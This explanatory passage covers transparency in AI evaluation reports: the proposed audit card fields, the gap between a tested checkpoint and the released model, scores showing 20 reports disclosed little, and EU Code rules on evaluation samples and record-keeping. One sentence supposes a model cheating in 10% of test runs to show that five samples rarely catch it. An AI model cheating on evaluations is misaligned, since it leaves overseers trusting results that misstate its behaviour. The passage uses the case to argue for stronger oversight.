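An evaluation report may be the only evidence a reader has about which model the testers used. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard set of facts for such reports, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. An audit card would describe the auditors, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, possible conflicts of interest, and any outside review. It would also state the assumptions, the limitations and the reasons for the main choices.

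Two of the proposed entries are directly relevant to substitutes. The auditor would state which changes would make the result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning, different system components or a new use. The auditor would also state whether anyone will repeat the evaluation, and when.

Suppose a card gives a result for a checkpoint from 3 May, with a note that the result expires after substantial further training. The company then keeps training the model until its release on 24 May. A reader who knows about the extra training can see that the result expired before the release. The card would not show whether the final model had gained 2 points or 18.

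To check whether the checkpoint's test results apply to the deployed model, the reader would also need a way to identify both sets of weights, such as their hashes, and a description of the training between the two. Both models' scores on a few of the same tests, with the same elicitation, would help most. The company could publish these scores for harmless tasks without revealing anything dangerous, though similar scores on harmless tasks would be only weak evidence about hazardous ones.

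Existing reports fell well short of even the basic card. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was covered minimally and 2 if it was covered fully. Reports averaged 1.25 for what the auditors had evaluated, but only 0.35 for access and resources. Thirteen reports got no points for access, and none got the full 2. One of the thirteen was METR's update of January 2025, the month in which METR reported on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That update did get full marks for describing its limitations. The scores measure how much each report disclosed, so a report with a low score may still describe a good evaluation.

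A regulator working under the EU Code should have more information. The company's report to the AI Office must describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ. It must include all relevant test results, with scores compared across versions, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but not to reliably find occasional problems. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random runs would include no cheating 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

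Companies must keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, but the required records don't include the weights. An investigator might therefore learn exactly how a company tested a model and still be unable to repeat the test. The public may learn much less, because a company has to publish a summary of its report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary can leave out commercially sensitive information. A company doesn't have to publish even a summary for a model it considers similarly safe or safer, so outsiders may be unable to check the comparison that justified the exemption.
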